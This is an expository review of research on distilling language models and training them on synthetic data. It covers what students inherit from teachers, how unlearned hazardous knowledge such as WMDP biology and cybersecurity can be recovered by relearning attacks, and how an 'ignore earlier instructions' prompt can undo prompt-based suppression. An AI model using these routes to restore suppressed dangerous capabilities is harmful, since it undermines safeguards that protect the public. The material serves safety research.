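In *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) trained small models on a large model's explanations and tested them on other subjects. The teacher was code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5 with at least 175 billion parameters. The students were FlanT5 models, which already had some training in following instructions. The teacher wrote 40 worked solutions to each of about 7,000 school maths word problems from GSM8K. The researchers kept the roughly 130,000 solutions with the right answer and trained the students to match the teacher's probabilities for its five most likely tokens, the most that OpenAI's interface provided.

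The off-task test was BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks such as working out dates and judging causes. Each model took it twice, once giving only answers and once explaining its reasoning first.

| Student | GSM8K before and after | Share of the gap recovered | BIG-Bench Hard, answers only | BIG-Bench Hard, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 billion parameters | 16.1% → 27.1% | 23% | 47.4% → 19.6% | 41.8% → 0.0% |
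| 3 billion | 13.5% → 22.4% | 18% | 39.9% → 3.2% | 35.8% → 0.0% |
| 760 million | 6.9% → 20.2% | 24% | 30.3% → 6.5% | 30.9% → 0.3% |
| 250 million | 3.0% → 13.4% | 17% | 24.2% → 3.1% | 25.9% → 0.1% |
| Teacher | 63.1% | | 56.6% | 73.9% |

The maths gains spread a little. The three smaller students improved by 6 to 26 points on three other sets of arithmetic problems. The largest student improved on two of them, one by only 1.1 points, and lost 4.1 points on the third. Performance got much worse on everything measured outside maths.

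Fu and colleagues interpret this as a small model giving up general ability to concentrate its limited capacity on one task. But many BIG-Bench Hard tasks have only a few possible answers, so a model that guessed would score well above zero. The students' zeros more likely mean that they had stopped answering in a form the test accepts, perhaps because they treated every prompt as a maths problem. The timing also fits this explanation. By the first check, after 10,000 to 20,000 training examples, the students had already lost all their ability to answer with explanations, while their maths scores rose gradually over the rest of training. If they had been trading one ability for another, the losses should have built up alongside the gains. A relearning test could show how much of the general ability remained.

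The experiment showed no sign that off-task knowledge leaked from the teacher, but it was a weak test because worked solutions to school arithmetic contain very few facts about anything else. The researchers didn't test programming, the teacher's speciality.

A teacher that writes explanations on a wider range of subjects has many more chances to include such facts. In the 2023 Orca project, Subhabrata Mukherjee, Arindam Mitra and others trained a student on explanations written by GPT-4. Kajitsuka and colleagues cite Orca as an example of distillation that aims to transfer general knowledge instead of skill at one task.

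### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether broad imitation works. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. The largest dataset had 150 million tokens and covered writing, coding, general questions and many other topics. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

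On benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the students did no better than before, and often worse. The table puts style and knowledge on the same scale. For style, the "teacher" column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, since even ChatGPT's own answers vary. Natural Questions tests knowledge of facts about Wikipedia subjects, and its rows are for the 13-billion-parameter student.

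| Measure | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Natural Questions, after the conversations | 20 | 15 | 31 | −45% |
| Natural Questions, after 6,000 similar questions | 20 | 27 | 31 | 64% |

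One example in the paper shows how the ratings went wrong. The student was asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, and it wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but Gudibande and colleagues judged the student's completely inaccurate. Crowd workers without training in the subject could easily have missed the errors.

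For the last row of the table, the researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. The student trained on them could have gained much of the 7 points without learning any new facts, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears that facts pass easily when the training data is about facts. The test counts only answers that match exactly, and ChatGPT's instructions were to answer in just a few words. The targeted student therefore practised giving short answers, whereas the student trained on conversations learned to write long ones, which may have contained the right name and still been marked wrong. Gudibande and colleagues themselves describe fine-tuning as mainly a way of teaching a model to extract knowledge it already has. A control student trained on equally short answers from a less knowledgeable teacher would help to separate the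 effect of answer format from that of new knowledge.

A teacher's style can affect a student's safety even if it includes no knowledge. The students also became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's text, because they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does. ChatGPT's developers had trained it to be harmless, but harmlessness was not part of the students' assigned task, so it is a welcome off-task disposition.

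The researchers concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a varied set of its outputs closer in size to the text used in pretraining, which was about a thousand times more than they had.

### Newer students and longer explanations

Later experiments have narrowed that conclusion by showing that written reasoning can pass on a demanding ability if there are enough examples. The DeepSeek students in Li and colleagues' maths experiments belong to the R1-Distill family, Qwen and Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's long written reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the Qwen students were trained on about 800,000 examples, and that DeepSeek got better results this way than by applying reinforcement learning directly to small models.

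The gains seem to be concentrated in reasoning. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) compared models on 27 kinds of task and found that distillation helped most with complex mathematical calculation, where the average improvement was 62.86%. DeepSeek's models led on 21 of the 27, but QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, did better on the other six, which included common-sense questions, open-ended factual questions and code generation. The comparison with QwQ-32B can't show what distillation added or removed, because QwQ-32B wasn't the students' starting point.

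DeepSeek-R1 is also a modest source of facts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model scored 30.1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, scored 24.9%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 47.0%. On a Chinese version of the test, R1 scored 4.3 points lower than V3. R1, a strong teacher of maths, is therefore a much weaker teacher of names and dates. The most useful test for leaked facts would compare each student's SimpleQA score with that of the Qwen or Llama model it started from.

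Modern students can also get worse at the subject they are taught. Kajitsuka and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 students, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on about 5,000 explanations of competition maths problems. The data came from earlier work that had compared students only with each other. When Kajitsuka and colleagues compared the students with the same models before training, most had become worse at maths. Runs with a tenth as many updates did less damage, so one possible cause is that training moved the students too far from a good starting point.

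They then chose tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which the teachers had a large lead. Fu and colleagues' students had collapsed on the same collection, but here the students trained on explanations of the tasks themselves. On the 15 tasks where the teachers led by more than 30 points, distillation consistently helped with 10 or 11, depending on the pair of teachers.

The best example was a task that involved adding the missing closing brackets to a sequence. A 1.5-billion-parameter student got 1% right before training. After training on explanations from a 72-billion-parameter teacher, it averaged 49.7% over three runs, which closed about four fifths of the gap. The teacher had supplied only 90 correct solutions. Students of a 14-billion-parameter teacher, which had supplied 49, averaged 13.0%. When the researchers gave students of both teachers the same questions, the average difference between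 them shrank from 18.5 points to 3.25. The stronger teacher's advantage therefore came mostly from the number of correct solutions it could write, which suggests that the students were learning the procedure for the task rather than something specific to one teacher.

Object counting was one of three tasks where the teachers' lead was slightly smaller. After training on explanations of how to count objects, a 7-billion-parameter student fell from 82% to between 40% and 56% on this task, depending on the teacher.

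Some researchers argue that a small student learns less from a much stronger teacher, an effect known as the capacity gap. *BRIDGE* (2026), for example, attributes this to long teacher reasoning, which it says overloads small students until they repeat themselves or stop before finishing. If length were the main cause, the effect should be clearest between a teacher that writes long explanations and one that writes short ones. Kajitsuka and colleagues found the expected pattern in only 2 of 10 tasks in that comparison, but in 8 of 11 when the teachers differed in size. A developer worried about leakage therefore can't rely on the difference in size to protect a small student paired with a very large teacher.

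A shared origin between teacher and student also matters less for written explanations than for number sequences. Qwen students improved on all five tasks for which they had Gemma teachers. Like a human reader, a model seems able to follow a worked solution written by an unrelated author. However, Kajitsuka and colleagues tested students only on the subjects they were trained in, so the results can't show whether the students also picked up off-task knowledge.

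### Stories with a 1,500-word vocabulary

A student trained from random weights on a synthetic corpus has no earlier knowledge for distillation to bring out, so everything it knows came from the corpus.

Eldan and Li (2023) built the deliberately narrow *TinyStories* corpus to find out how small a model could be and still write coherent English. They suspected that ordinary corpora cover too many subjects for small models to handle. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a three-year-old would probably understand.

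Repeating the same request produced nearly the same story, even at a high temperature. The researchers therefore collected about 1,500 simple words and required each story to include one verb, one noun and one adjective drawn at random, such as "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient". An equal split among verbs, nouns and adjectives would allow 125 million combinations. In many requests, they also asked for a feature such as a dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending.

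Student models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write fluent stories. GPT-4 graded the stories out of 10, as a teacher would grade a child's.

| Model | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the best story-trained students | 8.6 | 9.3 | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 large, 774 million parameters | 6.4 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 8.2 |

The largest student had only about 80 million parameters. GPT-4 had helped write the training stories, so it may have favoured students that wrote like it. Still, the printed examples show a clear difference between the students and GPT-2.

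The students also learned facts found in children's stories, such as that tired people go to bed. A student with 33 million parameters completed most of the factual prompts correctly, while one with a million completed none correctly. The researchers had no reason to test for chemistry or programming, and it is hard to see how the students could have learned either. The teachers could write about both, but a story about a girl and her snowman doesn't call for any chemistry. The researchers also kept only the 10,000 most common tokens in the students' vocabulary. A TinyStories student therefore has no single token for most technical terms, though it could still spell some of them out in pieces, whereas Hinton and colleagues' student kept an output for the missing digit.

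TinyStories is a good example of a narrow student trained by a broad teacher. The student can do little except tell stories because the developers restricted what the teacher wrote.

### Textbooks on every subject

Microsoft's phi models are the best-known attempt to train small students on broad synthetic text. Phi-1.5 (2023) had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained mostly on synthetic textbooks. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the company PleIAs and several European universities, says that phi-1.5 matched the benchmark scores of much larger models. Cosmopedia, an open project, then reproduced the method. The same paper says that both corpora had too little variety because they relied on one kind of request, for a textbook, and that later phi models went back to including selected web text.

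The phi models did less well on facts. *It's All Training* asked models about 500 subjects with Wikipedia articles, split each answer into separate claims and checked the claims against the subject's article.

| Model | Parameters | Claims the article supports | Claims it contradicts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 27.3% | 8.0% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 31.1% | 16.3% | 52.6% |
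| SmolLM2-360M | 0.36 billion | 26.0% | 16.0% | 58.0% |
| Baguettotron-600M | 0.6 billion | 42.1% | 11.0% | 47.0% |

Phi-4-mini made about the same proportion of supported claims as a model a tenth of its size. It contradicted the article half as often as the two smaller models from other developers, so it seems to have been vague more often than wrong. This fits the usual view that textbook-style data teaches reasoning and clear exposition better than particular facts. A textbook explains a principle many times but may mention a minor historical figure once or never.

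The comparison has two weaknesses. Phi-4-mini belongs to the later generation that also trained on web text, so its score doesn't reflect textbooks alone. The 500 subjects came from the corpus used to train Baguettotron, the researchers' own model, which gave it a large advantage over the other three. The comparison between Phi-4-mini and the models from other developers is fairer.

Off-task knowledge is hard to define for a phi model because its developers wanted it to be good at everything that textbooks teach. But if a developer used the same method to train a student for a narrow task, the teacher's output would determine which facts were in the student's training data.

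### Choices that decide what a corpus contains

**Seed topics** are the subjects that the teacher has to write about. Baguettotron's corpus, called SYNTH, shows how precisely a developer can control them. It contains almost 80 billion tokens and began with 58,698 Wikipedia articles. About 50,000 came from a list of vital articles that Wikipedia's editors maintain. The researchers added 8,698 specialised articles on law, medicine and chemistry after interim tests revealed gaps, and also used recipes from a sister site. For the 10,000 most important articles, the teacher wrote about every section. For the rest of the vital articles, it was given only the opening summary, which would keep out most of the detail. A developer who didn't want a student to know much chemistry could leave out the specialised articles, although the vital articles also cover some chemistry.

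**Vocabulary limits** alone are less effective than TinyStories suggests, because a teacher can explain a good deal of science in short words. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained small models on educational web text and on a simplified version of it. At 28 million parameters, models trained on the two versions scored within 1.4 points of each other on four tests, though many of the scores were close to guessing. The paper advises developers of synthetic data to cover a wide range of topics first and vary the wording afterwards. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants a narrow student would do better to restrict topics before wording. Simple words exclude technical terms, but the story format probably excluded most subjects from TinyStories.

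The facts come from the developer if the teacher is given **source passages** to rewrite, and otherwise from the teacher's memory. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes both approaches, using a single 7-billion-parameter teacher. In one, the teacher rewrites web documents in a better style, which should leave their content roughly unchanged. In the other, it writes new textbook passages for readers such as schoolchildren, college students or experts. These passages draw on the teacher's own knowledge, and a request to write for experts invites more specialised knowledge than a request to write for children.

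SYNTH's teacher always had a source passage in its input. One model read a section of an article and wrote a question about it. A second read the question, the section and a related passage, then wrote its reasoning and an answer. The researchers warn that other methods let a teacher add claims that its source doesn't contain, so its errors pass to the student. True off-task facts can pass to the student in the same way.

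Synthetic text written from sources can pass on many facts. *It's All Training* cites a 2025 project that trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a trillion tokens of study material based on Wikipedia. The model beat much larger ones at answering factual questions from memory. The phi models' weakness therefore comes from how their textbooks were made, not from a limit on synthetic text in general.

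Filters exclude whatever the developer can recognise, such as wrong answers, banned words or badly formed replies. They are least effective against a stray fact in an otherwise good passage, and they can also miss hidden signals like those that passed on a preference for owls. Developers can also add desirable text. One fifth of SYNTH's questions call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious reply. The researchers included these because a student trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything.

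The way text is organised affects scores even when the content stays the same. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) arranged synthetic sections into complete books and used them in place of natural books for part of a model's training. The average score rose by 1.09. When they kept the same text but treated each section as a separate document, the model scored 1.02 lower than with complete books. So a student that improves after training on a teacher's textbooks hasn't necessarily learned more facts from them.

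**The share of web text** may matter most for keeping a student narrow. Web text covers nearly everything, and a developer can't list in advance what it will teach. But a student trained without it has less broad knowledge. The Baguettotron models did much worse than comparable models on tests where broad knowledge helps, including the school science questions of ARC-Challenge. Web text also takes up space in a small model. *It's All Training* cites an experiment in which training on seven parts of junk to one part of useful text reduced a model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Developers of small models therefore have a reason to prefer narrow corpora even if they aren't worried about leakage.

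### Testing a student on what its corpus left out

Because SYNTH is based on a fixed list of articles, researchers can test whether a model trained on it knows about subjects outside that list. They asked their largest model about 600 well-regarded Wikipedia articles that weren't on the list. This model has 13 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. They compared it with OLMoE, which also uses only some of its parameters for each token but was trained on web text.

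| | Declined to answer | Accuracy of the claims that could be checked |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH student, subjects in the corpus | 20% | 82% |
| SYNTH student, subjects left out | 67% | 62% |
| OLMoE, subjects left out of SYNTH | 7% | 81% |

*It's All Training* treats this as evidence that a model can't report facts it never saw, just as articles about elephants won't teach it about giraffes. That seems mostly right, since the student declined to answer about two thirds of the time and did worse when it tried.

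But 62% accuracy is still high for claims about subjects that had no article in the corpus. Some of the correct claims probably came from other articles, because an entry on a country may well mention its rivers. Others could be safe guesses from the name. The rest may have come from the models that wrote the corpus. The two writers had learned from examples of reasoning and answers supplied by a leading language model, which the paper doesn't name in its account of the method. One writer was built on Gemma-3-12B, which had already learned about the world in pretraining. If either writer added a fact from memory, the student could have learned it. A clean-teacher control would use a writer that had never seen the 600 articles and check whether the student's accuracy dropped below 62%.

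The researchers did run a different control, with no teacher. They trained two more models with the same design and amount of computation as SYNTH's student, Baguettotron-600M. One was trained on English Wikipedia and the other on educational documents. Neither could answer multiple-choice questions in a valid form until it had extra training on conversations and exam questions. Even then, Baguettotron-600M scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones.

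Wikipedia contains the vital articles and many others, so the Wikipedia model had seen more facts than SYNTH's student. The teacher therefore probably contributed by presenting each section in about a hundred varied ways and by providing practice in arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and other tasks. The control can't separate the effects of these from the effect of any extra facts the teacher supplied.

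Written reasoning had a smaller effect than this. Without it, a student trained on the same questions and answers scored 41.8% instead of 42.2% on multiple-choice tests, and 22.0% instead of 24.3% on open-ended ones. The largest losses were 9.1 points on a test of common misconceptions and 10.0 points on a set of questions about nuclear science. Recall of facts fell by only half a point on average. Of these experiments, this one most directly tests what an explanation adds to an answer, and its results agree with Tang and Yang's separation of skills from facts. The test is limited because the teacher was given the source passage when it wrote its reasoning, so it had little need to add facts from elsewhere the way the teacher in the salt example did.

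A student trained on a narrow corpus can also learn what it lacks from later training. To show how easily their models adapt, the researchers made about 460 million tokens of synthetic text from telecommunications standards and related Wikipedia articles. Training on this text raised the 600-million-parameter model's score on a test of telecommunications knowledge from 41.6% to 56.7%. The original model also never attempted to call software tools, but after training on about 1.5 billion more tokens, 70% of them about tools, it scored 53.1% on a standard test of tool use. Those amounts are small by the standards of pretraining, so anyone who has a student's weights and a capable model to write the lessons could fill a gap that the first developer left on purpose.

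## Whether hazardous knowledge reaches the student

Developers often train a capable model to stop showing dangerous knowledge. A smaller student model distilled from it might learn only the safe behaviour, or might also pick up the knowledge that the teacher no longer shows. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested this with small models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), using Korean and multiplication as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Students that started from random weights learned to behave like their teachers but picked up little of the knowledge the teachers had stopped showing.

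### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Unlearning is further training that makes a model stop showing one capability while keeping the others. The developer supplies a forget set of examples of the unwanted capability and a retain set of examples of the capabilities to keep. Lee and colleagues used three methods. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well. Maximum entropy trains it to spread probability evenly over all tokens when it reads text like the forget set. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set in a random direction.

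Researchers usually test for hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Guessing among the four options scores 25%, but a model that scores close to that may still have the knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 43.10% to 26.47% on the cybersecurity questions by redirecting its activations while it ran. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than a point. The method changed none of the weights, so the model could use the knowledge again as soon as someone switched the redirection off.

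Unlearning methods that do change the weights are often easy to reverse too. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested one that had lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's biology questions to 26%. Three passes of retraining on text from the forget set raised the score to 51%. In a test that varied the amount of text, 60 samples were enough to raise it to 63%. WMDP has more than a thousand biology questions, so 60 samples can hardly have taught the model most of the answers it recovered, and most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

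Relearning tests like these are now a normal part of evaluating unlearning. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) treats robustness, which includes resistance to relearning, as a third measure alongside how much knowledge is removed and how much general ability the model keeps. The comparison is fair only if the models start from the same score, so *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares versions of two models that score almost the same before relearning.

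### Same outputs, different weights

Lee and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean. For comparison, they trained a second model, which they call the oracle, from scratch on the English alone. In a parallel experiment, a 300-million-parameter model learned all four operations of arithmetic, and its oracle learned only addition and subtraction. An oracle is what perfect unlearning should produce, since it never had the unwanted ability.

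They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's probabilities on both English and Korean text, until almost no difference remained. No unlearning method that works on outputs could do better. They also trained a third model to match the oracle in the same way, but from random weights.

For the relearning test, the researchers trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and took the best result at every step, to represent the most effective attacker. The bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly. The oracle learned much more slowly, and the model that had started from random weights learned at about the oracle's speed. The arithmetic models showed the same pattern.

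All three models had almost the same outputs before the test, so the difference must come from the weights. The bilingual model had retained its ability in Korean even though it had stopped using it.

### Students of suppressed teachers

Unlike the oracle, the teachers in the next experiment had Korean to pass on, because Lee and colleagues made them by applying the three unlearning methods to the original models. They then distilled each teacher into a student of the same design, which started from random weights and was trained to minimise the forward KL. The transfer set was the original pretraining data, so about half the text in the language experiment was Korean.

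The students could see so much Korean without learning it because they were trained only to imitate the teacher's probabilities, which carried almost no information about Korean. Maximum-entropy unlearning had raised the teacher's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, equivalent to choosing among 238,000 equally likely tokens from a vocabulary of about 256,000. Its loss on English barely changed, from 4.94 to 4.99. If the students had also been trained to predict the correct next token, they would have learned Korean from the text itself.

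With all three methods and in both experiments, the students behaved like their teachers but relearned far more slowly. Some were nearly as slow as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. Lee and colleagues show these results as curves, which don't give a share of the gap.

The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the maximum-entropy teacher. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student's resistance depends on how well the teacher separates the two kinds of ability. This fits the broader finding that a student learns what appears in its teacher's outputs and much less of what remains only in the teacher's weights.

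Distilling a suppressed teacher into a small pretrained model doesn't remove what the small model already knows. The protection Lee and colleagues found applies only to students that start without the suppressed knowledge. Nearly all the language-model students described so far were pretrained before distillation, often on web text that covers hazardous subjects. The bilingual model that learned to imitate the oracle, for example, was pretrained and kept its Korean even though its teacher was perfectly clean.

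### A cheaper, partly damaged student

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining it. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a cheaper method, called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), in which the student is a damaged copy of the suppressed teacher. Its starting weights are

θ_student = (1 − α) × θ_teacher + α × β × N

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the teacher to destroy and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the student keeps 40% of every weight and adds noise at 6% of its normal size. At α = 1 and β = 1 nothing of the teacher is left, and the student starts from random weights. Distillation then repairs the student until it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the abilities worth keeping.

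More damage gave more resistance and took more compute to repair. In the language experiment, resistance rose roughly in line with compute, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. In arithmetic, clear gains began only at about α = 0.55. The noise mattered less than α, and shrinking the weights alone could also work. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

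Lee and colleagues ran a test on hazardous knowledge with Gemma-2-2B, a publicly available model with 2 billion parameters. They suppressed its answers to WMDP's biology or cybersecurity questions, shrank every weight by a quarter, and repaired the model by training it on general web text, Wikipedia and conversations. They then tried several ways of making each version relearn the suppressed knowledge and reported the most successful. In every case, the repaired models relearned more slowly than the suppressed ones.

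The repaired models scored 4.88 points lower on MMLU on average. Other unlearning methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability, so UNDO had no clear advantage here. Damaging the models more before repair gave even worse results.

| Share of each weight removed (α) | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

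MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to the small amount of repair. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Gemma-2-2B saw in pretraining, while repairing the small models at α = 0.6 took about 35% of the original data for language and 20% for arithmetic. They expect that a company with the original data and more compute would avoid the loss, which is plausible but untested. The evidence on real hazard questions comes from a student that kept three quarters of its teacher's weights. The much stronger result, for students that kept none of the weights, comes from tests on Korean and arithmetic in models of at most 300 million parameters.

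### Why random facts leaked and Korean mostly did not

These results are consistent with Behrens and Zdeborová's finding that students can recover withheld random labels, because their teachers still gave the right label when asked. A student that copies a suppressed teacher also copies its near-uniform probabilities on Korean text. As seen with the bilingual model, whatever lets the teacher relearn quickly is in its weights, not in the outputs the student copies.

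The suppressed teacher's outputs on English could still contain traces of its knowledge of Korean, in the same small probabilities that leaked random labels. If those traces helped much, students of suppressed teachers would have relearned Korean noticeably faster than the oracle, but in the best cases they were barely faster. Distilling at a higher temperature would be a useful further test, because it strengthened the leak of random labels.

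The protection also depends on how thoroughly the developer has suppressed the knowledge. Some teachers withhold it only because their prompt tells them to, and another instruction can bring it back. *DUET* (2026) trained a student on such a teacher, using questions about Harry Potter. When the researchers told both models to ignore earlier instructions, the student resisted better than its teacher because it had learned to refuse without a prompt. The experiment tested only prompts, so the knowledge might still return after a little retraining.

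Suppression also does not affect subjects that the developer overlooks. The teacher's outputs still reflect its knowledge of those subjects, and that knowledge can pass to students in all the ways that earlier experiments found, including through unrelated text. The students that Mansurov and colleagues trained, for example, gained exam skills from such text.

### Leaving hazardous text out of pretraining

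Instead of suppressing hazardous knowledge, developers can avoid teaching it to the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological threats. Their simplest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more careful version, which sent some of the flagged documents to a trained classifier, used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

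A study comparing filtered and unfiltered models found that WMDP's biology questions are a poor test in their usual form, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% and the unfiltered model scored only about 50%. The study therefore also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version the filtered models did no better than guessing, and filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

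The filtered models also resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, one of those added safeguards, but did not affect the filtered models. The oracle and the bilingual model differed in the same way, at a much smaller scale.

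O'Brien and colleagues see Lee and colleagues' work as a proof of concept that supports the same conclusion. But Lee and colleagues stopped their main relearning tests at 500 steps, so we don't know whether a distilled student would resist relearning for 10,000. O'Brien and colleagues also caution that 10,000 steps is still few in absolute terms. They think an attacker's main obstacle would be getting good training data rather than compute, and note that WMDP's own datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

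The hard part of filtering is catching nearly every hazardous document, which is necessary because even a few are enough for a model to start learning the subject. *DETER* (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and removed 20% of all tokens to catch 99% of medical documents. More than half the documents it removed were not medical. A threshold that balanced missed medical documents against wrongly removed ones would have left 15% of the medical documents in.

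Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, which wastes less text. Their method became more effective as models grew, and it slowed the largest model's learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reserves some of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject so that the developer can remove them later. Unlabelled documents on that subject still mostly changed the reserved parameters, so missing some documents matters less. Suppression followed by distillation avoids the labelling problem because the teacher's outputs determine what the student learns about each document.

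A filtered model can still use hazardous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood retraining combined with a supplied passage. Distilled students would probably have the same weakness, since answering questions about a passage is a general skill that most developers want to pass on.

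Dispositions may behave differently from knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that earlier attempts to filter out toxic text did not reliably make models safer, and suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents but not for general tendencies. A commenter on *distillation robustifies unlearning*, a LessWrong post about Lee and colleagues' paper, doubted that distillation would reliably pass on deeper properties such as a hidden goal. The subliminal-learning experiments show that at least some simple preferences do pass from teacher to student, so a teacher with suppressed knowledge could still pass on unwanted habits.

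O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite hazardous biology documents with false information, hoping that models trained on them would learn wrong answers. But the training often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. They suspect that biology-like text made the models better at spotting likely answers without teaching them the facts. A higher WMDP score in a student trained on synthetic text is therefore weak evidence that hazardous knowledge passed from its teacher, unless a clean teacher's student, trained on similar text, does not show the same rise.

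### Hazard tests on ordinary students

Published hazard scores for distilled or synthetic-data models are hard to find. The developers of SYNTH, the encyclopaedia-based corpus from the previous section, argue in *It's All Training* that their models pose limited risk because they are small and learned from encyclopaedic sources instead of web text. They cite no hazard test in that argument. The inference is reasonable, but the corpus includes specialised articles on chemistry and medicine, so a WMDP score would have been useful.

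*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, stresses that a lower WMDP score is only a proxy and does not prove that a hazardous capability is gone. The review also highlights figures from tests closer to real work, but these concern much larger models or people who use AI. In one test, a frontier model answered 43.8% of laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for experts. In another, novices with AI help did about four times as well on computer-based tasks as those without it. The review advises caution about both figures because such benchmarks have limits, and neither figure shows how much of the ability would pass to a student through distillation.

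The most direct evidence about hazardous abilities is *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), which found that training on harmless outputs from a neighbouring scientific field recovered about 40% of the gap on hazardous chemistry tasks. Outputs from more distant fields recovered much less, so the 40% figure does not apply to every student. For example, a news summariser is presumably further from hazardous chemistry than a chemistry tutor is.

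Nobody seems to have measured whether hazardous knowledge reaches a narrow student that a developer trained for an ordinary task. Lee and colleagues suppressed the knowledge before distillation, and O'Brien and colleagues used no teacher at all. But O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, and two of them would allow a good comparison with a clean teacher. The two have the same design and amount of training and differ mainly in whether the data included text on biological threats. After the same training to follow instructions, each could teach a copy of the same small student to summarise news. Researchers could then compare the two students on the stricter biology questions, before and after some relearning. The unfiltered model knows little biology by current standards, so finding no difference would be only weak reassurance about a far more capable teacher.

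## How leaked knowledge is detected in a finished student

People examine a finished student to answer one of two questions, which need different tests. A company that sells access to a model may want to know whether a competitor's model was trained on its outputs. A developer who distilled the student already knows the teacher, and wants to know what the student learned besides its task.

### Watermark traces

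A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text that lets its developer recognise the text. In a common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a random "green list" of tokens, for example a quarter of the vocabulary. The model raises the logits of green tokens, so it writes them more than a quarter of the time. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student trained on watermarked text picks up a weak version of this preference for green tokens.

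The teacher's owner can look for that preference by prompting the suspect model and counting green tokens. A model that never saw the watermark produces them 25% of the time. When Sander and colleagues could see only the student's text, they scored 600,000 tokens. With that many tokens, the standard error of the green share is 0.056 percentage points, so a share of 25.3% would be more than five standard errors above 25%.

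Sander and colleagues trained a Llama-1 student on 100,000 instructions and answers from a Llama-2 teacher, and varied the share of watermarked text. They measured the evidence with a p-value, the probability that a model never exposed to the watermark would show at least as strong a signal. With the student's weights but no record of its training text, they got a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when 5% of the text was watermarked. With access only to the student's answers, they needed about 10%. If the teacher's owner had kept the text it wrote for the student's developer, 1% was enough with either kind of access.

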